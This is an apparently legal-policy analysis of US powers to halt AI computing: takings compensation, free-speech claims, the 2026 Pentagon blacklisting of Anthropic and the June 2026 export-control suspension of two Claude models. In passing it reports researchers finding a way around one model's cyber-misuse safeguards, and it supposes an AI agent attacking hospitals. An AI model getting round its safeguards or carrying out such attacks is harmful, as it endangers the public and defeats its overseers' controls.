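If the servers belonged to an American company and the attack came from its own AI agent, the same officials might have equally good evidence but no clear power to act. They could ask the company to stop, look for a state law that applies or seek a court order, but a quicker hearing would not give them that power.

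Officials must wait longer to act when there is no emergency. If American officials feared only that a foreign-owned data centre might be used for spying in future, *Ralls* would require them to disclose the unclassified evidence and wait for the owner's response, which could easily take several weeks. Chinese officials also have to wait if they use the penalty route. In an urgent case, officials in either country can act the same day, but American officials are more likely to have to defend the order before an independent judge the following week.

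## Must the United States pay for a halt it orders?

If the government orders an American operator to leave its chips idle for 18 days, the operator will probably receive nothing, even if it did nothing wrong. If officials instead take over the chips and run their own programs on them, the government must normally pay a fair rent, which could be as much as $8.64 million in the earlier example. In both cases the operator usually has to claim the money afterwards, so the claim does not keep the machines running.

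The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". The government most clearly takes property when it seizes or occupies a building, but since 1922 the Supreme Court has accepted that a rule can also be a taking if it goes too far. The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* explains that a rule can cost an owner as much as a seizure. But owners rarely win claims that a rule is a taking, especially when the rule is temporary.

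### When the government takes over a business

In May 1943, with coal miners threatening a national strike, President Roosevelt ordered the Interior Secretary to take possession of the mines. The government made the managers act as its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and put up signs reading "United States Property". It kept the Pewee Coal Company's mine until October. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the seizure was a taking.

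The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. The mine had lost $36,128.96 under government control, but a lower court had awarded only $2,241.26, the cost of extra payments to workers that a wartime labour board had called for. Four justices thought the government should normally bear all the losses of a business it runs. Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote for the award, thought it should pay only for losses it had caused. The other four would have awarded nothing, because the company had not shown that the seizure left it worse off.

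An operator with 10,000 chips could prove its loss more easily, since the chips have a market rent. If officials used them for 18 days, the starting point for compensation would be $8.64 million, less any running costs the government paid. The operator might also claim for customers it lost permanently. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Court allowed such a claim by a laundry that the Army had taken over during World War II.

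Congress has written a similar rule into some statutes. Section 606, the wartime communications power, requires just compensation when a government department uses or controls a private facility. The President sets the amount. An owner who rejects it receives 75 percent and can sue for more, so an operator offered $8.64 million would get $6.48 million while it sued. But the section lists closing a facility separately from using or controlling it, and the compensation requirement seems to cover only use or control. If the President only closed a data centre, its owner might get nothing under the section.

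### The gold mines of 1942

The closest precedent for an order to leave machines idle is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board, which managed American industry during the war, ordered the closure of gold mines it considered nonessential. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except maintenance. Small mines were exempt, and any owner could appeal to the Board by letter on grounds of exceptional hardship. The order lasted until 30 June 1945.

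The Board wanted mining equipment and skilled miners to go to copper and other essential mines, but fewer miners moved than it had hoped. Six companies sued in the Court of Claims, which at the time heard money claims against the government. The court agreed that the order was arbitrary and had taken the companies' right to mine.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The government had not occupied or used the mines and did not need the gold. Losing the most profitable use of a property does not by itself entitle the owner to payment. The Court added that temporary economic restrictions were insignificant compared with the loss of life in war, an argument that would carry less weight in peacetime.

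Justice Harlan, dissenting, pointed out that the government had got everything it wanted from the mines by closing them. He wrote that if it had occupied them and left them empty, it would plainly have had to pay, and he saw no reason why the owners' rights should depend on whether officials physically took possession. He also stressed that the order fell on a small group of companies, unlike wartime controls on prices and rents.

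His objection is convincing for some halts of computing. Suppose officials order a data centre to shut down for 18 days so that its electricity can go to an arms factory. The chips are harmless, and one company bears the cost of a shutdown that benefits everybody. The majority's reasoning would probably still leave the company without compensation. If the chips are running an attack on hospitals, the owner has a much weaker case for making taxpayers cover its losses.

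The government may have to pay for idle goods if it is reserving them for itself. *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*, a U.S. Court of Claims ruling that the Supreme Court later overturned, describes an earlier case in which owners had to keep their silk during wartime until the government requisitioned it. The court in that earlier case treated the freeze as a taking. An order to stop using chips that the Defense Department planned to acquire the following week would look similar.

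### The nuclear plant that never opened

In 1970 Allied-General Nuclear Services obtained a permit to build a plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, that would recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. It needed a second licence to operate it. In April 1977, with the plant nearing completion, President Carter announced that he was indefinitely deferring commercial plutonium recycling, because other governments might use the plutonium for weapons. The nuclear regulator ended most of its licensing proceedings that December. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the owners did not revive their application. They sued the United States for $500 million, according to the U.S. Claims Court's *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*.

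The plant's owners lost in 1988 before the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most money claims against the government. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988) gives two independent grounds for the ruling. The court held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and it considered the spread of nuclear weapons such a danger. It also held that the owners built the plant knowing they might never get an operating licence. Officials had encouraged the project but never promised a licence.

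The second ground is weak against most AI operators. An American data centre needs no federal licence to run ordinary AI programs, and its owner has usually run them lawfully until the order. The government could reply that the owner had read years of warnings about AI, but if that were enough, hardly any company in a controversial industry could rely on existing law.

The safety ground is more useful to the government, though later cases have narrowed it. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a state whose rule left land worthless could not avoid payment just by calling the banned use harmful. Chips and copies of a model resemble movable goods more than land, and the Court also said that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make the goods worthless.

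Customers have an even weaker takings claim. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), a company had built a costly fleet to carry used fuel to Barnwell, and the fleet became useless. The Federal Circuit held that losing a customer to a government decision is not a taking. A hospital that rents computing from a halted data centre would probably lose for the same reason. The fleet's owner could still pursue a separate claim that the government had broken an implied contract, so an operator or customer with a federal promise would do better to sue on that promise.

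### The 18-day halt under the Penn Central factors

Courts judge most claims about restrictive rules with three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. As the Congressional Research Service (2005) lists them, a court considers:

- the economic impact of the rule;
- how far it interferes with the owner's reasonable expectations when investing;
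- the "character" of the government's action.

The economic impact is small, which counts heavily against the operator in the example. The 18-day halt cuts what it earns in a year after running costs from about $120.5 million to about $111.8 million, a fall of 7 percent. If the chips last five years, 18 days is only 1 percent of their working life. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building as an automatic taking, because the land would regain its value when the ban ended. According to the law firm Nossaman, the mining company Reoforce lost a similar claim even though federal restrictions may have stopped its mining completely for a time.

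The operator has a stronger case on expectations if it complied with the law and had no warning. An operator that rented chips to a customer under American sanctions would have a weak case on this factor, since it should have expected the government to intervene. The third factor would favour the government if the order was meant to stop an attack, but would help the operator if the order singled out one company to save electricity. Even with both factors in its favour, the operator would probably receive no compensation for so short a halt.

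An operator's claim for compensation becomes stronger the longer the halt lasts. In *Tahoe-Sierra* the Court suggested that judges should be especially sceptical of building bans lasting more than a year. AI chips also lose value faster than land. After a two-year halt, newer chips might have made the operator's machines hard to rent at a reasonable price, so lifting the order would not restore their lost value.

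Anthropic would have had similar difficulty claiming compensation for its two models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated 12 June, reports that its other models stayed available. Willison (2026) quotes the company's 30 June announcement that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. The company could have argued that it had no reason to expect the order, since it had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the government before release. But it lost the use of the two models for only 18 days, and the government did not take either of them for itself.

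### Payment comes after the halt

An operator with a takings claim against the federal government must normally sue in the Court of Federal Claims within six years. That court can award money but generally cannot suspend the order. Other courts can suspend it, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that they may not block an authorised taking if the owner can sue for compensation later. A takings claim therefore does not delay the halt.

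The Supreme Court ruled on the gold mines almost 16 years after the order, and Pewee waited nearly eight years for its $2,241.26.

Companies sometimes raise takings arguments early to try to stop a law. TikTok did so in 2024 against the act that would ban it from the American market unless its Chinese owner sold it, and an appeals court rejected the argument. The AI company xAI made a takings argument against a California law requiring it to disclose information about its training data. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, a judge refused in March 2026 to suspend that law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secrets.

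A company that argues its halt was unlawful can weaken its own claim for compensation. The Federal Circuit hears takings claims only over authorised acts. A mistaken order can still count as authorised if it fell within the officials' general duties, but not if they had no power to issue it. A company that says they had no such power should seek an injunction immediately, since the Supreme Court noted in the gold-mine case that this, not compensation, is the usual remedy for arbitrary government action. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the June order an unprecedented use of export-control law, so Anthropic would have had this problem too.

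The dispute over bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, shows how owners can lose out. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2026) recounts that two companies destroyed their bump stocks to comply with a federal rule and sued for compensation in 2019. The court dismissed the claim because governments need not pay for dangerous goods they ban. The Federal Circuit agreed with the result, but reasoned that the companies had no property right to be free from a valid reading of the gun laws. In 2024, five years after the companies destroyed their goods, the Supreme Court ruled that the government had misread those laws.

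Under China's written law, an operator that proved the 18-day halt unlawful could claim its $2.7 million in continuing costs, but an American operator might recover nothing because of the federal government's immunity.

### Could the prospect of payment still slow officials down?

Officials might hesitate to order a halt because they expect the government to have to pay for it, even though payment would come years later. In the gold-mine case, the government estimated its potential liability at $30 million to $60 million. It also faced a long political dispute. In 1943 members of Congress introduced bills to cancel the order, and from 1945 they introduced bills to compensate the owners. Those bills failed, but in 1952 Congress let owners sue after the normal deadline, and committees of both houses repeated an earlier finding that the order had been an administrative error. An official who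 remembers such a dispute may well want stronger evidence before signing another order.

For a short halt, the financial risk is too small to justify much delay. If the operator had a 5 percent chance of winning its full $8.64 million in court, the expected cost would be $432,000. An attack causing $1 million of damage an hour would do that much harm in 26 minutes. Unlike a Chinese county, the agency usually would not have to pay the award itself, because a permanent federal fund pays most judgments against the United States.

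By contrast, a broad order that kept five million chips idle for a year, at the same $2 an hour, would cost operators about $88 billion in revenue. Even a 5 percent chance of having to pay them that amount would give the government an expected cost of $4.4 billion, and the long duration would strengthen their claims. The Justice Department and the White House would have good reason to argue about such an order for weeks.

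An executive order that President Reagan signed in 1988 requires federal agencies to consider whether an action might be a taking before they act. Before an agency restricts the use of property for health or safety reasons, it must identify the risk and estimate what the government might owe if a court later found a taking. In an emergency, it can do this after it acts. The order also exempts military and foreign-affairs functions, and an agency could cite that exemption when it halts computing under sanctions or export-control law.

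## Does free speech law protect AI models and computing in the United States?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, would probably not stop an order to halt computers that are attacking hospitals. A company would have a much better chance of blocking an order to shut down its model if officials issued the order to punish the company for its opinions.

An AI company challenging an order to halt computing can argue that its code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are speech, that the model's answers are speech or information users have a right to receive, or that the government is punishing it for its views. The first two arguments depend on what the order stops, and the third depends on why officials issued it.

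### Is a model speech because it is code?

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The government treated encryption as a munition at the time, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one. It reasoned that programmers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas, so the licence rule restrained speech before publication.

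The Supreme Court requires unusually strong procedural checks for such a rule. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it held that the censor must decide quickly and, to ban a film, must itself go to court and prove its case there. The export rules set no firm time limit and allowed no ordinary court review. If a halt order counted as this kind of restraint, officials would have to go to court, whereas normally the operator has to sue.

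However, the appeals court withdrew the Bernstein ruling later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its export rules, and the court never ruled on the question again. *Junger v. Daley* set a more lasting precedent in 2000. A law professor in Ohio wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and an appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. It added that code also makes machines do things, and that the government may regulate this function if the rule serves an important interest and restricts little more speech than necessary.

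Model weights have a weaker claim to free speech protection than source code, because nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code to learn how a program works. Researchers do study weights, though, and a company could still argue that publishing them is protected because it lets other scientists examine and build on its work.

Even if a court accepted that argument, it would rarely help against a halt order, because such an order stops programs from running, and Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish them. The operator with 10,000 chips in the earlier example could still publish its source code while its chips stood idle. The encryption cases would be much more useful to a developer that officials had forbidden to post its weights for download.

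### Are a model's answers speech?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a company seeking free speech protection for its chatbot's answers must show that they are the company's own speech or that users have a right to receive them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered both arguments in a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. At that early stage, she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's words as speech, but she let the company assert its users' rights.

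AI companies can point to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. A developer makes similar choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a particular tone. But Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a human has made an expressive choice if an AI tool decides what to remove.

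The users' claim is better established. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the rights of the people receiving the mail, even though the foreign publishers may have had no American rights. Customers of a halted AI service can also go to court themselves, as one did over the June 2026 export order.

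Users have stopped a shutdown in this way at least once. In August 2020 President Trump ordered restrictions on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, under the sanctions law IEEPA. American users sued, and on 19 September, the day before the ban was to start, a judge in San Francisco suspended it. Many Chinese-speaking Americans had no practical substitute for WeChat. The judge accepted that the government had considerable evidence of a general threat from China, but found little evidence that banning the app for everyone would address it. The government could have banned WeChat from official devices instead. The app stayed available, and President Biden revoked the order in 2021.

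Users of a halted AI model would usually have a weaker case, because they could switch to a competitor's model the same day. Their case would be stronger if the government halted every advanced chatbot at once.

The Supreme Court was less sympathetic in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). An April 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app by 19 January 2025 or lose the American market. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Court heard the case on 10 January and unanimously upheld the law a week later. It assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. But it accepted that Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, a reason unrelated to what people said on the app.

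The government had also argued that China could manipulate which videos Americans saw. The Court did not rely on this argument, which would have raised harder questions because it concerned the content of the videos. An official who halts an AI model because it leaks users' data could therefore rely on the TikTok ruling much more easily than one who halts it because they dislike its answers about an election. A court would probably require the second official to have a compelling reason and to issue the narrowest workable order.

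The TikTok ruling is also a poor precedent for an official acting alone, because Congress had investigated the app for years, passed a law that named it and allowed nearly nine months for a sale. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow.

### The exemption for informational materials

In 1988 Congress exempted informational materials from IEEPA, barring indirect as well as direct restrictions on them, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to material in any format. If the exemption applies, IEEPA gives the President no power to issue the order, so an operator does not need to show that the government's reasons are weak.

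The government defended its 2020 ban on TikTok downloads by saying that it was restricting business dealings, not videos. The judge replied that the restrictions would indirectly stop Americans from exchanging videos and other informational materials with people abroad.

An AI company would also have difficulty relying on the exemption for its model's answers. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally do not protect material that is not fully created at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot's answer does not exist until a user asks for it. But a court might reject the Treasury's reading of the exemption, since judges no longer have to defer to it.

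The exemption would not help an operator whose servers were sending malicious programs to hospitals. It also does not limit orders under the Defense Production Act or the wartime communications law, which have no similar clause.

### Closing a building where people also publish

*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) suggests that officials can usually close a data centre for reasons unrelated to speech, even if that takes newspapers' websites, university archives and chatbots offline. In that case, a sheriff's deputy had seen prostitution in an adult bookshop near Buffalo, New York. State law allowed a court to close premises for up to a year if they were used for prostitution. The owner argued that closing the shop would stop him from selling books, which the First Amendment protects.

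The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment did not apply to the bookshop's closure. The state was responding to prostitution, which is not speech, and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere. The same reasoning would cover a data centre that officials close because of a fire risk or a cyberattack. A newspaper with a server in the building would lose its website for a while, but it could move to another data centre.

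The Court recognized two exceptions. A court must look more closely if the conduct that led to the order was itself expressive, or if the law singles out people engaged in expression. An operator could invoke the second exception against a law that allowed officials to halt only chatbots. The government would reply that the law targeted dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. In the TikTok case, the Court admitted it had never set out a clear test for such disputes.

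Justice O'Connor added that the result would be different if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop because of its books. A data-centre operator would therefore want to know whether officials had ignored the same fire risk at other sites.

The bookshop won later in 1986 under New York's own constitution. The state's highest court ruled that officials had to show that a narrower measure, such as arresting the offenders, would not work. A data centre in New York could use that ruling against a state official, but not against a federal one.

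### How the government blacklisted Anthropic

Companies that claim the government is punishing them for their views need evidence of officials' motives, which is usually hard to get. Anthropic had an unusual amount of such evidence in 2026, after a dispute over how the US military could use its AI model, Claude. The government tried to stop every federal agency and military contractor from dealing with the company, though it did not switch Claude off.

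American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company's terms for the military had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

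That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote existing surveillance law. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Both sides discussed the dispute publicly. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act against it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

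At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for some agencies, including the Defense Department, to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Several agencies began cutting off access that day.

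Officials wrote their legal justification afterwards. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two procurement laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

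Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, whose memo had called the company hostile, emailed Amodei about the contract to say they were "very close".

### The California rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. On 9 March it sued in San Francisco over the social media orders and the section 3252 designation. It challenged the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

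The government's lawyer conceded at a hearing in San Francisco on 24 March that Hegseth's ban on contractors had "no legal effect", according to Law&Crime's *Judge smacks down Pete Hegseth's 'directive' after sternly grilling Trump admin lawyer*. The lawyer said he did not know why Hegseth had posted it. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the orders and the designation. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* found evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, and that the designation was probably unlawful and arbitrary. Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

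The injunction came 27 days after the social media posts and 17 days after Anthropic sued. An 18-day halt challenged on the same timetable would have ended nine days before the ruling.

Lin reached her final decision on 27 August, after the government submitted its records. To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win if it proves that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

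The government argued that Anthropic's position in a contract negotiation was not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused its terms quietly. It also argued that it was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years, but officials had acted only when it rejected the contract, and they had kept negotiating after those statements. The government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into future models, and asked the judge to defer to the military's assessment of that danger.

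These arguments have some merit, because Anthropic's refusal and its criticism came at almost the same time. But Lin relied on the officials' own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk. The ban also went far beyond keeping suspect software out of military systems, because it covered civilian agencies and contractors' private business.

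Lin also ruled that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before acting. Officials had shown no urgency, and had allowed themselves six months to stop using Claude. She cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese company the department had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit had required the same steps as in *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, unless officials could show a particular need for speed.

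Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Lin found that a reply from Anthropic could easily have corrected this serious misunderstanding. She also found that Hegseth had claimed milder measures would not work, with no sign that he had considered any.

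The judgment made the injunction permanent, and Lin refused the government even a short delay, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

### The opposite result in Washington

By contrast, three D.C. Circuit judges refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while they considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes their four-page order, in which they described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, but agreed to decide the case quickly.

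Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the refusal a "victory for military readiness" and said the military needed full access to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. AFPI, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed a brief supporting the government. It argued that a supplier can create a risk by withholding or altering technology even if it does not intend sabotage.

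On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could change Claude after deployment, but the court considered Anthropic's control over training sufficient, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

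The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority concluded the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. The judges found the procedure fair because the department had promptly given notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision. Hegseth had also formally declared the matter urgent, a step missing from Lin's account of section 3252. The majority considered any earlier procedural failings harmless because a prior reply "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which takes the quotation from Anthropic's petition.

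That reasoning makes a prior hearing much less valuable, because an official who has firmly made up his mind can argue that hearing the company would have been pointless. Judge Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law and warned that contractors would have to accept a secretary's terms or risk being labelled a national security threat.

The two courts considered different laws and measures, so both decisions can stand for now. The majority's explanation is more plausible for a designation limited to the department's own systems and contracts than for the President's ban, which also covered agencies with no part in the contract dispute. But the courts disagreed about officials' motives in the same dispute, so a company has little reason to be confident that it could prove punishment.

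On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. While the designation stands, military contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department, although Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business with them.

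### When a free speech claim could stop a halt

Suppose officials have network logs showing that the operator with 10,000 chips is attacking hospitals, and they order it to halt a week after its chief executive criticised the President. The claim that code is speech would fail because the order stops an attack rather than a publication. Under *Arcara*, most claims by other tenants would fail too. The operator could allege that the order was punishment for the criticism, but the government could use the logs to show that it would have halted any operator in the same position.

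If officials kept the chips off after engineers had fixed the problem, or closed the company's other data centres without evidence against them, a judge would have much better reason to suspect that officials were punishing the company. The company could ask for an injunction against the whole order or only the part that went beyond what the danger required. If officials halted a chatbot because they disliked its political answers, users could also sue to keep receiving those answers. The WeChat case suggests that users could win before the halt began, but only if officials announced it in advance.

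In an emergency, a claim that an order punishes speech would not delay the first order, because the operator would normally sue after its machines had stopped. The prospect of such a claim might encourage officials to limit the order to the dangerous machines and explain why, but it could also lead them to hide their motives. Judge Lin could quote the President and the Defense Secretary because both had posted their reasons online. If an official sent the same order in a bland, confidential letter, the company would have much less evidence to show a judge.

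## How did the United States take two AI models offline within hours in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter barring foreign nationals from using two of its AI models without a licence. The letter did not explain the danger. It did not order Anthropic to switch the models off, but Anthropic did so for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign. Officials could act quickly because they treated the letter as needing no hearing, public notice or approval from other departments, and because export-control law rules out the usual way of challenging an order in court.

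### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about it, which set off a 24-hour scramble.

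At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before providing either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to do so, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It disabled both models that evening.

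Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and intense daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

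In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also offered officials earlier access to powerful new models and a share of its computing for government research. Noqta, a technology site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, which would mean the company got its models back on conditions that no statute sets out.

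### Why a ban on foreign nationals stopped everyone

Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a tourist in New York and an engineer on a temporary visa in California as well as a user in Paris. An online service may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but it cannot determine citizenship from these. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately.

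Keeping only American business customers would not have reliably excluded foreign users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that many companies connect AI models to their internal tools. A foreign employee might send a request through an American bank's software, and Anthropic would see only the bank's account.

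The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) warns in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them.

The 26 June arrangement dealt with nationality by approving whole organisations, including their foreign staff. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado counts roughly 100 American institutions with access to Mythos 5 and treats the arrangement as proof that officials had narrower options than a global shutdown. That is probably right for Mythos 5, because it had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were. It is less clear for Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use. Officials could also reply that they agreed to the list of approved organisations only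 after two weeks of work on the safeguards.

### What each side says happened

Officials describe the order as a last resort. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious weakness, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the company put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5*, a news digest, reports that officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency before asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to the digest, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model.

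Anthropic agrees that officials raised a weakness, but says the weakness was narrow and that they gave only verbal evidence of it. It considered the results minor and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce them too. Before the launch, it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the British institute and private testers. It knew of no one who had caused harm by getting around them. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported its view in an open letter. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process, set by statute and based on technical facts.

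These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Officials may have spent hours asking for a withdrawal, as they say, without giving Anthropic anything in writing that its engineers could check, as Anthropic says. The main disagreement is about how dangerous the weakness was, which outsiders can judge mostly from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had reached that view of the original safeguards by 12 June, the order would be hard to justify, but its researchers may have reached it only during the talks.

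Anthropic trained an additional filter during the halt, but that does not settle the matter either. Officials can argue that the order produced a safer model, while Anthropic can argue that it would have built the same filter with the model still running. Because the Pentagon had blacklisted the company a few months earlier, some observers suspected that the government was punishing it.

### The is-informed letter and the laws behind it

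The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally restricts a product by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. BIS has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A public rule often follows. The June letter was broader than any before it, covering nearly every foreigner in the world instead of a few named buyers.

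Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits the order well. One is section 744.22 of the export regulations. The text published by BIS allows an is-informed letter if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran or a few other countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick restricted foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence use he feared. The government's best answer is that Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities apart. A Russian intelligence officer could pose as a French student, so a ban on Russians alone might have achieved nothing.

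Under the same section, BIS must start from a presumption that it will refuse a licence. Anthropic's formal option was to apply for one, so it had good reason to negotiate instead.

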